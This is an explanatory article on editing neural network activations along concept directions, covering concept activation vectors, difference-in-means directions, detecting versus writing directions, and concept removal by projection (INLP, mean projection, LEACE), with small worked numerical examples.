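# Removing and adding concepts in neural networks by editing activations along concept directions

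## Activations, concepts and the two basic edits

Editing activations along concept directions is a family of techniques for changing how a trained neural network responds to an input. Partway through its computation, the network represents an image or a sentence as a long list of numbers, called activations. A researcher shifts this list along a direction associated with a human concept, such as stripes, gender or politeness, and the network runs the rest of its computation on the shifted list. Researchers use such edits to explain a classifier's decisions, to keep protected attributes such as gender out of decisions, and to control the topic or tone of the text that a language model writes.

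### Layers and activations

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights fixed by training, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for a given input is its activation. (Latent representation, hidden state and embedding mean much the same thing.) A list of d numbers can be treated as a point in d-dimensional space, or as an arrow from the origin to that point, which is why we can talk about directions. In real networks, d is in the hundreds or thousands. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) uses, among other models, GPT-2-XL, a 2019 language model whose activations have 1,600 numbers each. In a language model, every token (a word or piece of a word) has its own activation at every layer.

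Choosing a layer to edit divides the network into two parts. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2021) calls the part from the input up to that layer the "bottom" and the part after it the "top". For an input x, the bottom b produces the activation h = b(x), and the top t computes the network's output t(h). Anyone with access to the network's internals can replace h with another vector h′ and compute t(h′). Because the top receives no other information about the input, the result is exactly what the network would have output if the bottom had produced h′. In a language model, the top receives one vector per token, and the editor may change some or all of them.

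### An example in two dimensions

A made-up network with only two numbers at the edited layer shows the geometry. For some input, the activation is h = (2, 1). The concept of interest has direction v = (0.6, 0.8), and a second concept has direction u = (1, 0).

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates:

v · h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2

Lengths and angles follow from the dot product. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself, so h has length √5, or about 2.24, and v has length 1, which makes it a unit vector. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. For v and h, the cosine is 2/2.24, or about 0.89, so the angle is about 27 degrees. Two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, when their dot product is zero.

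Because v has length 1, v · h is how far h extends along v. A perpendicular from the tip of h to the line through v meets that line 2 units from the origin, so v · h = 2. This number measures how strongly the concept is present in h, to the extent that v captures the concept.

The top of this small network outputs the probability of a class. It takes the first coordinate of the activation, subtracts 1, and applies the logistic function s(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For h = (2, 1), the probability is s(1), about 0.73. The first coordinate equals u · h, so the class depends only on the second concept's reading. But u and v are about 53 degrees apart (u · v = 0.6), so any step along v also moves the activation along u.

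### Concepts as directions

*Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of work on image networks, defines a concept as a notion that people can describe in natural language. The relevant concepts are those that people can use to label an input: a kind of scene, an object or one of its parts, a material, a texture, a colour. In practice, a set of examples defines the concept. To define stripes, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, would gather photographs of striped objects and a set of random photographs. The examples need not come from the network's training data, and the concept need not be one of the classes the network can output. Some of their experiments used as few as 30 images from a search engine.

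Researchers test whether a layer carries information about a concept by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the layer's activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers placed at different points in the network, because probes measure the network without changing it. They trained probes along ResNet-50, an image classifier, to predict the class of each picture. The error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. A linear probe for a yes-or-no concept computes w · h + c from the activations h, where training sets the vector w and the number c, and predicts yes when the result is positive. The vector w is a direction in activation space. Kim and colleagues use it as the concept activation vector (CAV), which is one of several ways to choose a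 concept direction.

These methods rely on the working assumption that many concepts correspond to directions in activation space, usually called the "linear representation hypothesis". *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives one formal version, in which the activation h is a sum of vectors, one for each concept it encodes. If this holds, editing a concept means changing one term of the sum. Early support came from word embeddings, which assign a vector to each word. Subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as though a single gender direction separated both pairs.

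Even if the assumption is right, a space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually orthogonal directions, and a language model has to represent far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes as background to steering, networks fit the extra concepts in by letting their directions overlap. The 53-degree angle between u and v crudely illustrates this overlap.

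The assumption is less well established than its popularity might suggest. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 new papers using the term in 2025, up from 11 in 2023, and a substantial share of the work they review relies on the hypothesis to justify a linear method. Its strong form, that networks represent every feature by a direction, has clear counterexamples. Two language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and several arrange the numbers in addition problems along a spiral. The weak form, that some features have directions, has plenty of support but is nearly impossible to refute, because finding a feature without a direction does not contradict it.

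The result can also depend on the choice of concept. The survey describes a network that other researchers trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", accuracy reached 99% at one of the middle layers. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a concept direction has a definite meaning only for a specified model, layer, concept and dataset. They also distinguish between the claim that one can read a concept linearly from the activation and the claim that later layers use it. The literature often conflates the two. A probe provides evidence about the first claim but cannot by itself establish the second. For someone editing activations, the assumption is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about one concept at one layer of one model.

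### Removing and adding

To remove a concept, subtract from the activation its component along the concept's direction:

h′ = h − (v · h)v

The dot product sets how much to subtract, and v sets the direction. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) did this to word embeddings in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, using a gender direction as v. In the example, h′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), and the new reading v · h′ is zero. The top then computes s(−0.2) from h′, so the probability of the class drops from 0.73 to 0.45.

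To add a concept, add a multiple of its direction:

h′ = h + αv

The researcher chooses the steering strength α. With α = 1, the activation becomes (2.6, 1.8), the reading rises from 2 to 3, and the probability rises to s(1.6), about 0.83.

Removal subtracts the amount of the concept present in each activation, while addition moves every activation by the same step. For h = (2, 1), the reading is 2, so a step of α = −2 gives the same result as removal. For an activation of (0, 1), the reading is 0.8, and the same step changes it to −1.2, whereas removal would change it to zero.

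A researcher can use both edits at once. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) uses a single formula to remove an activation's component along one concept's direction and add another concept's direction at the same relative size. The paper applies this edit at all layers and every image token position, for example to replace "ant" with "iPod".

### Other ways to intervene

Turner and colleagues sort interventions on language models by whether they act on the weights, the decoding step that picks each word, the prompt, the token embeddings, or the activations. Three of the first four are easy to confuse with activation editing.

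To test whether stripes matter to a classifier, someone could paint the stripes out of the photograph. The bottom of the network then determines how h changes, and the new picture may differ from the old one in more than its stripes. An activation edit skips the bottom and sets h′ directly, so h′ may be an activation that no input could produce. Turner and colleagues see some promise in this. They imagine a model that has learned to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. Perhaps no prompt would make it write eloquent mathematics, but an activation edit might switch on its eloquence and its mathematical ability together. Such edits also need caution, because training fitted the top of the network only to activations that the bottom produced.

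Retraining changes a network's weights, which affects its behaviour on every later input. An activation edit leaves the weights unchanged, so switching it off restores the original network. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that activation editing also usually needs less data than conventional fine-tuning. Some methods combine editing and retraining. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) remove a concept from the activations just before a classifier's last layer, then retrain that layer on the edited activations.

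The third alternative is to build the network around named concepts from the start. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) train networks in which one layer has one unit per concept, and the final prediction is computed only from those units. Because each concept has its own unit, there is no need to search for a direction. Their model for grading arthritis in knee x-rays has ten such units, for features such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, they can overwrite that unit's value, and the model then recomputes the grade.

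An ordinary network offers no such guarantee. When Koh and colleagues fitted linear probes to a standard bird classifier, the probes got 9.3% of the concept labels wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models. They concluded that ordinary networks do not readily allow straightforward interventions on concepts. Two years later, Schwalbe listed editing along a concept vector and overwriting a concept's output as two forms of concept intervention. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) explains, however, that extra information can leak through a bottleneck model's concept units, and that a final stage that relies on this leak responds less well when someone corrects a concept.

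Koh and colleagues warn that intervening on a concept changes its value inside the model but not in the world, and the same is true of activation edits. Any resulting shift in the model's output is therefore evidence about the model, not about the concept's effects in the world. For example, a model may use swelling to predict arthritis because the two occur together, even if causing a knee to swell would not give anyone arthritis.

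### A short history

Bolukbasi and colleagues published their work on gender in word embeddings in 2016, and Benjamin Schmidt had independently proposed removing gender dimensions in the same way. Around the same time, image generation researchers were adding a "smile" direction to make faces smile. Kim and colleagues applied the idea to image classifiers with concept activation vectors, in a paper that Schwalbe counts as one of two cornerstones from 2018. They measured how sensitive a prediction was to a tiny movement along a concept's direction. Abid and colleagues took full steps along such directions to find which concepts would correct a mistake. In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues returned to removing concepts from language representations. They objected that earlier work relied on a few hand-picked gender directions, so they learned the directions from data and removed them one after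 another. Other erasure methods followed. Steering language models became popular in 2023, when Turner and colleagues added the difference between a model's activations on "Love" and on "Hate" while the model was writing, although others had searched for steering vectors by optimisation the year before.

Anthropic applied the same approach to its commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5. It had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, ran the stories back through the model, and extracted a vector for each emotion from the activations. Steering along these vectors changes the model's behaviour. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) accepts this result but disputes labelling the vectors as emotions. Stories about frightened people are also stories about dangerous situations, so a method that extracts whatever the stories share cannot distinguish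 a direction for fear from one for danger.

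## How a concept direction is found

To find a concept direction, a researcher collects activations at one layer and looks for a direction along which they vary with the concept. Most methods use labelled examples, and different methods can give considerably different directions for the same concept. Some of this difference is sampling noise, and the rest arises because detecting a concept and changing it require different directions.

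### Recipes that use labelled examples

To build a CAV for stripes, Kim and colleagues train a linear classifier to separate the activations of striped photographs from those of random ones. A convolutional layer produces a grid of numbers for each channel, so they first flatten these grids into one long vector. The classifier's output for an activation vector h is w · h + c. The decision boundary is the set of activations where this output is zero, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in more. The vector w is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the striped side. The CAV is w scaled to length 1.

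Several kinds of classifier work. Logistic regression treats s(w · h + c) as the probability that the concept is present, and training picks the w and c that make the true labels as probable as possible. A support vector machine (SVM) places the boundary to make the gap between the two sets as wide as possible. Both usually penalize large weights, and the researcher has to choose how strong the penalty is.

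The choice of negative examples also shapes the direction. With random photographs as negatives, w reflects whatever distinguishes striped pictures from pictures in general. Kim and colleagues also train "relative" CAVs with photographs of dots and meshes as negatives, so that w reflects what distinguishes stripes from other textures. Concept examples are usually scarce. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) gives an average of about 50 per concept in Broden, a widely used set of images with concept labels, whereas random examples are practically unlimited.

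The difference in means needs the same data but no training:

v = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

This method has no penalty to tune, and Wenkmann and Garreau cite another group's measurement in which it was, on average, 46 times faster than fitting a classifier.

A third method reverses the classifier's task and predicts the activation h from the label t, which is 1 for inputs with the concept and 0 for the others. The model is h ≈ tp + b, with the vectors p and b fitted by least squares. Each coordinate of p is an ordinary regression slope, the covariance of that coordinate with t divided by the variance of t. For a yes-or-no concept, p is exactly the difference in means, because the best prediction for t = 0 is the average activation without the concept and the best prediction for t = 1 is the average with it. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde,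 Dreyer and colleagues (2025) call p a "pattern" and the classifier's w a "filter", terms from brain imaging. The regression form allows extra assumptions, for example that most coordinates of p are zero. It also allows labels that are not yes or no, and Schwalbe lists a family of methods called regression concept vectors for concepts with continuous values.

### Why the best detector can be the wrong direction to write with

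The two-number network shows how a classifier's w and the difference in means come apart. Suppose that the concept, when present, adds v = (0.6, 0.8) to the activation. The second concept, when present, adds 2u = (2, 0), and the two occur independently. Four inputs cover the combinations:

| Activation | Concept present | Reading along v | Reading along (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | no | 0 | 0 |
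| (2, 0) | no | 1.2 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | yes | 1 | 0.8 |
| (2.6, 0.8) | yes | 2.2 | 0.8 |

The average activation is (1.6, 0.8) with the concept and (1, 0) without it, so the difference in means is (0.6, 0.8), which is v. But v is a poor detector of the concept. The reading v · h is 1.2 for one activation without the concept and only 1 for one with it, so no threshold on v · h classifies all four activations correctly. This happens because u and v overlap, so the second concept also raises v · h.

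An SVM trained on these four points finds the direction (0, 1). This is perpendicular to u, so the second concept has no effect on the reading, and any threshold between 0 and 0.8 sorts the points perfectly. The direction is also about 37 degrees away from v.

For an edit, the ranking reverses. As before, adding v to h = (2, 1) raises the class probability from 0.73 to 0.83, just as it would rise if the concept had appeared in the input. Adding the classifier's direction, (0, 1), gives (2, 2), and the probability stays at 0.73 because the top of the network uses only the first coordinate. Someone who edited along the classifier's direction would wrongly conclude that the concept has no influence on the class.

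A concept can have a detecting direction, which measures how much of the concept an activation contains, and a writing direction, along which the activation moves when the concept changes. Scaling the detecting direction to w = (0, 1.25) makes w · v = 1, so w measures the concept in units of v. Then w · h = 1.25, which is correct because h = 1.25v + 1.25u. The dot product v · h = 2 is too high because 0.75 of it comes from the second concept. LEACE, a method for erasing concepts, also uses one direction to measure a concept and another to change the activation.

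With noisier data the tilt is usually only partial. Pahde and colleagues derive its size for a concept that shifts activations by (1, 0). Around each group's average, the activations have variance σ² in every direction, plus a distractor: extra variation, of variance 1, along the direction (sin τ, cos τ). Consider the detecting directions (1, w₂). All of them separate the averages of the two groups by exactly 1, whatever the value of w₂, but they differ in how widely the readings scatter. The scatter is smallest when

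w₂ = −(sin τ cos τ) / (σ² + cos² τ)

With τ = 45 degrees and σ² = 0.5, this gives w₂ = −0.5. The variance of the readings falls from 1 to 0.75, and the direction tilts about 27 degrees away from (1, 0). The groups are still the same distance apart but less spread out, so they overlap less, and fitting either logistic regression or an SVM tends to give the tilted direction. The tilt disappears only when the distractor is exactly parallel or perpendicular to the concept. Collecting more data does not remove it, because the best classifier is itself tilted.

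Differences in scale between coordinates can also separate the classifier's weights from the direction in which the concept shifts activations. If a concept shifts activations by (1, 1) and an unpenalised logistic regression has weights of (1, 1), the two directions are the same. Making the first coordinate of every activation ten times larger changes the concept's shift to (10, 1), but it makes the matching weight ten times smaller, so the weights become (0.1, 1). The two directions are then 79 degrees apart. Pahde and colleagues note that people training CAVs commonly skip the rescaling that would reduce this problem.

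The difference in means has its own weakness when concepts occur together. Suppose that three quarters of the inputs with the first concept also have the second, but only a quarter of the inputs without the first do. The averages become (2.1, 0.8) with the first concept and (0.5, 0) without it. Their difference is (1.6, 0.8), which equals v + u, so moving along this direction adds both concepts. The SVM's direction stays at (0, 1) because the four points have not moved. Balancing the examples would restore v, but that requires knowing which other concept to balance. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future work.

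### Tests with planted concepts

Pahde and colleagues compared the recipes in real networks by creating datasets with concepts whose true directions they could measure. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC2019, a collection of about 25,000 photographs of skin lesions. In a dataset of children's hand x-rays, used for estimating bone age, they brightened 20% of the images in one age group. They also generated cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by one part, such as a red wing of a certain shape, with all other parts random. They then made pairs of images with and without each concept, and took the difference between each pair's activations as the true direction for that image.

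In VGG16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers, the difference in means had a higher average cosine similarity with the true directions than the SVM's direction did, at every layer and on all three datasets. The SVM was better at separating images with the concept from images without it. The comparison somewhat favours the difference in means, because the "true" direction is itself a difference between activations with and without the concept. But that difference is also what someone adding the concept would want to reproduce. The difference in means was also more robust when the researchers reduced the number of examples or mislabelled some of them.

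Pahde and colleagues then used the directions to repair networks that had learned to rely on the planted concepts. They retrained each network with a penalty on the output's sensitivity to changes along the concept direction, and tested it on images that all contained the concept. With a timestamp on every skin image, the unrepaired VGG16 classified 28% correctly. Repair raised this to 30–37% with four kinds of classifier direction and to 69% with the difference in means. Accuracy on clean images fell from 82% to 80%.

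The advantage was much smaller in other networks. On the same task, the difference in means beat the best classifier direction by 71% to 69% in ResNet50 and by 73% to 72% in a vision transformer. On the brightened x-rays, the transformer did marginally better with logistic regression. For sticking plasters, which already appeared in some of the skin images, all the directions gave similar accuracy. Better alignment therefore helps, but how much depends heavily on the network. Pahde and colleagues still recommend a classifier for detecting whether a concept is present.

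### Directions without labels, and learned pairs

All these methods require someone to name the concept and collect examples of it. Other methods find directions in the activations first, and someone names them later. Matrix factorisation arranges many activations as the rows of a table and approximates it as the product of two smaller tables. One of these tables lists directions, and the other lists how much of each direction each activation contains. Forms of matrix factorisation include principal component analysis, which requires the directions to be orthogonal, and non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows no negative entries. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary, which often contains more directions than the activation has coordinates. Schwalbe also describes a method that groups the activations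 of image regions into clusters and uses the cluster centres as directions.

Someone then has to inspect each direction to work out what it represents, and the wanted concept may not be among them. When Pahde and colleagues applied non-negative matrix factorisation to the skin-lesion network, the best direction it found matched the timestamp better than the SVM's direction but worse than the difference in means.

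Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, also use no labels. They learn a detecting direction and a writing direction for each concept, which they call decoding and encoding directions. They work with image classifiers, in which each patch of the image has its own activation. In the simplest version of their model, a patch's activation equals as + bd, where s is the writing direction, a is the amount of the concept, d is a distractor, and b is the amount of the distractor. A detecting direction w recovers the exact value of a if w · d = 0 and w · s = 1, as (0, 1.25) does in the example above.

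Conversely, one can recover s from w by computing the reading w · h for each patch and regressing the activations on these readings, just as the pattern recipe regresses them on labels. With many concepts, this can mix one concept's direction with another's. A patch that shows a car does not show a tree, so high readings for cars coincide with low readings for trees, and the estimated car direction partly encodes the absence of trees. Doumanoglou and colleagues avoid this by using only patches in which the detector finds the concept.

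The method learns all the pairs together. It sorts patches into clusters, with each patch in as few clusters as possible, and each cluster's boundary gives a detecting direction. A penalty keeps each concept's detecting direction perpendicular to the other concepts' writing directions. Another term in the training objective links the directions to the network's decisions by pushing the network's prediction to be as uncertain as possible when every detector's output is inconclusive. On synthetic data with three known concepts, the method recovered all three writing directions. Without the perpendicularity penalty, the typical error in the measured amounts rose from 0.06 to 0.31.

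The researchers name each direction afterwards by comparing the places where its detector responds against labelled images. They can then edit one concept in part of a picture. To remove the concept from a patch, they move the patch's activation along the writing direction until the detecting direction gives a reading typical of patches without the concept. To add a concept, they move the activation until the reading is typical of patches that contain it.

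They demonstrate this with a ResNet18 trained to recognise types of scene, which labels one photograph "driveway" with 69% confidence. Removing the road from the activations leaves "driveway" as the top label but lowers its confidence to 30.5%. Adding a building in the road's place changes the label to an outdoor apartment building, at 22%. In a separate edit of the same photograph, removing the building raises confidence in "driveway" slightly, to 70.4%, and adding an aeroplane in its place changes the label to "runway", at 57%. These changes match what a person would expect, and making them in two steps separates the effect of losing one concept from the effect of gaining another, though a single photograph can only illustrate the method.

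A small experiment with chess pieces better tests whether the distinction between detecting and writing matters. Doumanoglou and colleagues trained a network to recognise bishops, knights and rooks, with the word "rook" printed as a watermark in the corner of half the rook images. The network classified 93% of clean test images correctly. When every image had the watermark, it classified every piece as a rook, and accuracy fell to 34%. Their method found a pair of directions for the watermark without any prior information about it, and the writing direction had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the difference in means. Subtracting the right amount of the writing direction wherever the detector found the watermark raised accuracy on the watermarked images to 65% without retraining, and lowered accuracy on clean images by one point. Subtracting along the detecting direction instead brought no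 improvement. The two edits differed only in the direction subtracted, although the network is tiny and the watermark artificial.

### Checking that a direction is real

Any two sets of examples will produce a direction, whether or not they differ meaningfully. When activations have more coordinates than there are examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate the training examples perfectly, even with arbitrary labels. A researcher should therefore measure the classifier's accuracy on held-out examples. If that accuracy is low, the classifier has not found the concept. High accuracy shows that w detects something that generalises, but it is little evidence that w is a good direction for editing activations. In the cartoon-bird experiment, most of the classifiers that Pahde and colleagues trained were more than 90% accurate on new images.

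Another check is to repeat the fit with new random examples. Kim and colleagues typically train 500 CAVs for a concept, each against a different batch of random images, and keep the concept only if the resulting sensitivity scores differ consistently from the score expected by chance. Wenkmann and Garreau show that, with the concept examples fixed, the CAV approaches a limiting vector as the number of random examples N grows. Its variance around that limit shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, so using four times as many random examples roughly halves the typical deviation. For the difference in means, this follows because the variance of an average of N independent activations is proportional to 1/N. They prove similar results for logistic regression and SVMs, and their experiments on images, text, tables and multimodal data agree.

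Stability is only limited evidence that a CAV captures its concept, though. The vector that the CAV approaches as random images are added depends on the concept examples, so more random images cannot make up for an unrepresentative set of striped photographs. Refitting also doesn't remove a systematic tilt, because every new fit reproduces it. Wenkmann and Garreau show that a score that counts only the signs of sensitivities can stay unstable even when the CAV has stabilized.

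Comparing an edit with edits of the same size along random directions tests whether the effect is specific to the concept direction. In the chess experiment, nine out of ten random directions left accuracy on the watermarked images unchanged. The tenth raised it by 15 percentage points, about half the gain from the writing direction, so a comparison with only one or two random directions could mislead.

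A direction can pass all these checks and still be specific to the data and layer it came from. Wenkmann and Garreau cite others' work in which CAVs for the same concept, trained on different datasets, had low cosine similarity. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) derives conditions under which CAVs from different layers are inconsistent, which is one reason explanations based on them can conflict. The same study found that a CAV can depend on where in the image the concept appears, and it recommends exploring how concepts are associated in the dataset and the model before relying on a direction.

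One simple way to look for such associations is to sort new images by the cosine similarity between their activations and the CAV. Kim and colleagues trained a CAV for "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three most similar pictures showed pinstripes, possibly because of the suits and ties in the CEO photographs.

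## Removing a concept by projection

An edit removes a concept if you can no longer tell from the edited activations whether the concept was present. Projection can do this by removing all variation in the activations along one or more directions. The calculation is simple, but the choice of directions determines whether the edit removes the concept and how much other information it removes.

### Orthogonal projection

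Take one unit direction v and look for the activation closest to h whose reading along v is zero. The shortest way to change the reading is to move along v itself, so the answer has the form h′ = h − tv for some number t. Its reading is v · h − t, because v · v = 1, and this is zero when t = v · h. Hence

h′ = h − (v · h)v

Any other activation with a zero reading differs from h′ by a vector perpendicular to v, so by Pythagoras's theorem it is farther from h than h′ is.

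With v = (0.6, 0.8), this edit earlier turned h = (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying h by the matrix P = I − vvᵀ gives the same result. Here I is the identity matrix, and the entry of vvᵀ in row i and column j is the product of the ith and jth coordinates of v. P therefore has rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). P is a projection, which means that applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. It maps every activation in the plane onto the line through (0, 0) and (0.8, −0.6).

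With several directions, subtracting the components one after another works only if the directions are orthogonal. Suppose that someone removes v from h and then removes u = (1, 0). The first step gives (0.8, −0.6) and the second gives (0, −0.6), whose reading along v is −0.48, so part of the first removal has come undone. The remedy is to replace the directions with mutually orthogonal unit vectors q₁, …, qₖ that span the same space, and to subtract the component along each:

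h′ = h − (q₁ · h)q₁ − … − (qₖ · h)qₖ

The resulting activation lies in the nullspace of the original directions, which is the set of vectors that have a reading of zero along every one of them. In the two-number network, u and v span the whole plane, so removing both turns every activation into (0, 0).

### Zero or the average

Zero is not necessarily a neutral amount of a concept. The four inputs used earlier to compare concept directions, (0, 0), (2, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (2.6, 0.8), have readings of 0, 1.2, 1 and 2.2 along v. Their average is 1.1, and zero is the lowest of them. Setting every reading to zero erases the differences between inputs, but it also shifts the whole set of activations by −1.1v. To avoid the shift, set each reading to the average reading m instead:

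h′ = h − (v · h − m)v

For h = (2, 1), this gives (2, 1) − 0.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.46, 0.28), and the class probability falls from 0.73 to 0.61. Setting the reading to zero lowers the probability to 0.45. Both edits hide the original reading equally well, because each gives every input the same reading. The outputs differ because the top of the network has fixed weights, so its output depends on how far the edit shifts the activation.

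Using the average also makes the edit smaller. Replacing every reading with a constant c moves the activations by a mean squared distance of the variance of the readings plus (m − c)². Over the four inputs, that is 0.61 for the average and 0.61 + 1.21 = 1.82 for zero. The choice doesn't matter if the next layer is retrained, because that layer's constant term can compensate for the shift. But if the rest of the network stays frozen, a change in output after zeroing may come partly from the shift and not from the loss of the concept.

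### Iterative nullspace projection

Information about a concept can lie along many directions. Ravfogel and colleagues look for these directions using iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Each round trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, then projects the activations onto the classifier's nullspace, so that classifier no longer works. The next round trains a new classifier on the projected activations. The process stops when a new classifier can do no better than always guessing the most common label. Each classifier can use only the variation that remains after earlier rounds, so its direction is orthogonal to all the earlier ones.

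"Null It Out" tested INLP on word embeddings, using the 7,500 words most associated with men and the 7,500 most associated with women. At first, a linear classifier separated the two sets perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP its accuracy was 49.3%, no better than chance, though a small nonlinear network still reached 85%. Ten rounds of INLP, which learns its directions from data, reduced linear accuracy to 54.4%, whereas removing ten directions that people had chosen from word pairs such as "he" and "she" reduced it only to 80.7%.

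INLP needs so many rounds partly because it removes the concept's detecting direction and not its writing direction. On the four inputs above, an SVM finds the direction (0, 1). Projecting it out leaves first coordinates of 0 and 2 for the inputs without the concept, and 0.6 and 2.6 for those with it. A threshold of 0.3 still classifies three of the four correctly, so INLP runs a second round. The only direction left is (1, 0), and removing it turns every activation into (0, 0). This removes both the concept and the second concept, and the network now gives every input a class probability of s(−1), about 0.27.

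Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that INLP can do damage even under favourable conditions. They assume that some coordinates of the activation depend on the concept, that the others serve the network's main task, and that the concept coordinates alone can predict the concept perfectly. The probe therefore does not need the task coordinates. But if the task coordinates also predict the concept for the examples closest to the decision boundary, a classifier that maximises the gap between the groups, such as an SVM, will give the task coordinates some weight, because tilting the boundary moves those examples further from it.

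In a made-up example, the first coordinate represents profession and the second gender, and the examples closest to the boundary are (1, 1) for one gender and (−1, −1) for the other. These examples lie 1 unit from the boundary with the direction (0, 1) and 1.41 units away with the tilted direction (0.71, 0.71), so the SVM selects the tilted direction. Suppose two people have the same profession coordinate and lie at (1, 3) and (1, −3). Projecting out the tilted direction moves them to (−1, 1) and (2, −2). A profession classifier that uses only the first coordinate could not distinguish them before the edit, but now it separates them by gender. Kumar and colleagues prove that later rounds cannot undo this mixing, and that enough rounds can shrink the activations to zero.

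Their experiments started with classifiers that did not use the concept at all, so removing it should have changed nothing. In one task, the classifier judged whether one sentence contradicted another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". Whenever the concept and task labels were correlated in the data given to INLP, repeated rounds of INLP eventually lowered the classifier's accuracy to chance. On two sets of tweets, with gender and race as the concepts, accuracy fell below 60%.

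Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In an artificial task, the classifier detected number words, and the concept to remove was sentence length. The two labels agreed in 80% of the examples. Kumar and colleagues stopped INLP when task accuracy began to drop, and found that changing a sentence's length then changed the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the edit. These tests kept the task classifier frozen, and retraining it might have recovered some of the loss. Even so, the result matters to anyone who removes a concept to test whether a frozen model uses it, because these classifiers lost accuracy although they had never used the concept.

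### Mean projection

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, skip the classifier and project out the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept. For the four inputs, that difference is v. After the projection, the two inputs without the concept are at positions 0 and 1.6 along the direction (0.8, −0.6), and so are the two inputs with it. The groups now coincide, so the concept is gone after one projection, where INLP needed two rounds. The gap between 0 and 1.6 still encodes the second concept, which INLP destroyed.

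The advantage also holds for real embeddings. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the gender experiment, one mean projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, and INLP needed 14 rounds to match it. They also listed the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words before and after each edit. Mean projection changed 8 of the 120 neighbours, and the full 35 rounds of INLP changed 43.

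INLP raised the correlation between the embeddings' similarity scores and human judgements of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489, whereas mean projection raised it only to 0.385. But when Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed mean projection with 34 projections along random directions, the correlation rose to 0.478 on average. Most of INLP's improvement therefore came from reducing the number of dimensions and had little to do with gender.

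INLP removes far more directions than mean projection when a concept has many values. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) used 779 projections with INLP and 41 with mean projection to remove 41 kinds of grammatical relation from the language model BERT.

Mean projection can work poorly when a few outliers pull a group's mean away from most of its members. Suppose that, after an edit, four inputs without the concept all have a reading of 0, and four inputs with it have readings of 1, 1, 1 and −3. The two means are equal, yet a threshold of 0.5 classifies seven of the eight inputs correctly. Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose replacing the mean with a multidimensional version of the median, which guarantees a bound on the number of misclassified points. This median takes a lot of computation in high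 dimensions, so they recommend the mean in practice.

### When every linear predictor fails

The outlier example shows why we need to define what it means for linear prediction to fail. Ravfogel and colleagues originally defined failure by accuracy, so that linear prediction fails if no linear classifier is more accurate than always guessing the most common label. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the average loss, where a loss is a penalty for wrong predictions. The definition covers every loss that is convex in the prediction, meaning that the loss of an average prediction is never more than the average of the losses. Squared error and the logistic regression loss are both convex. Activations are linearly guarded if, for every such loss, no linear predictor w · h + c has a lower average loss than the best constant prediction.

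The theorem is that activations are linearly guarded exactly when inputs with the concept and inputs without it have the same mean activation. If the concept has more than two values, the mean activation must be the same for every value.

Equal means are sufficient because a constant prediction then does at least as well as any linear predictor. A linear predictor's average prediction for a group is its prediction for the group's mean activation, so groups with the same mean have the same average prediction. Because the loss is convex, using this average as the prediction for every input gives each group an average loss no higher than the original predictor's.

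To see why equal means are necessary, it is enough to look at logistic regression with two groups. Let p be the share of inputs with the concept, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the mean activations with and without it. The best constant prediction is the probability p, which corresponds to w = 0. At that point, the derivative of the average loss with respect to w is

p(1 − p)(μ₀ − μ₁)

If the means differ, this is not zero, and moving w slightly towards μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss, so the constant is no longer the best linear predictor. In the outlier example the means are equal, so logistic regression would learn a constant, even though a well-placed threshold would get seven of the eight right. Guardedness in this sense therefore does not always imply chance accuracy.

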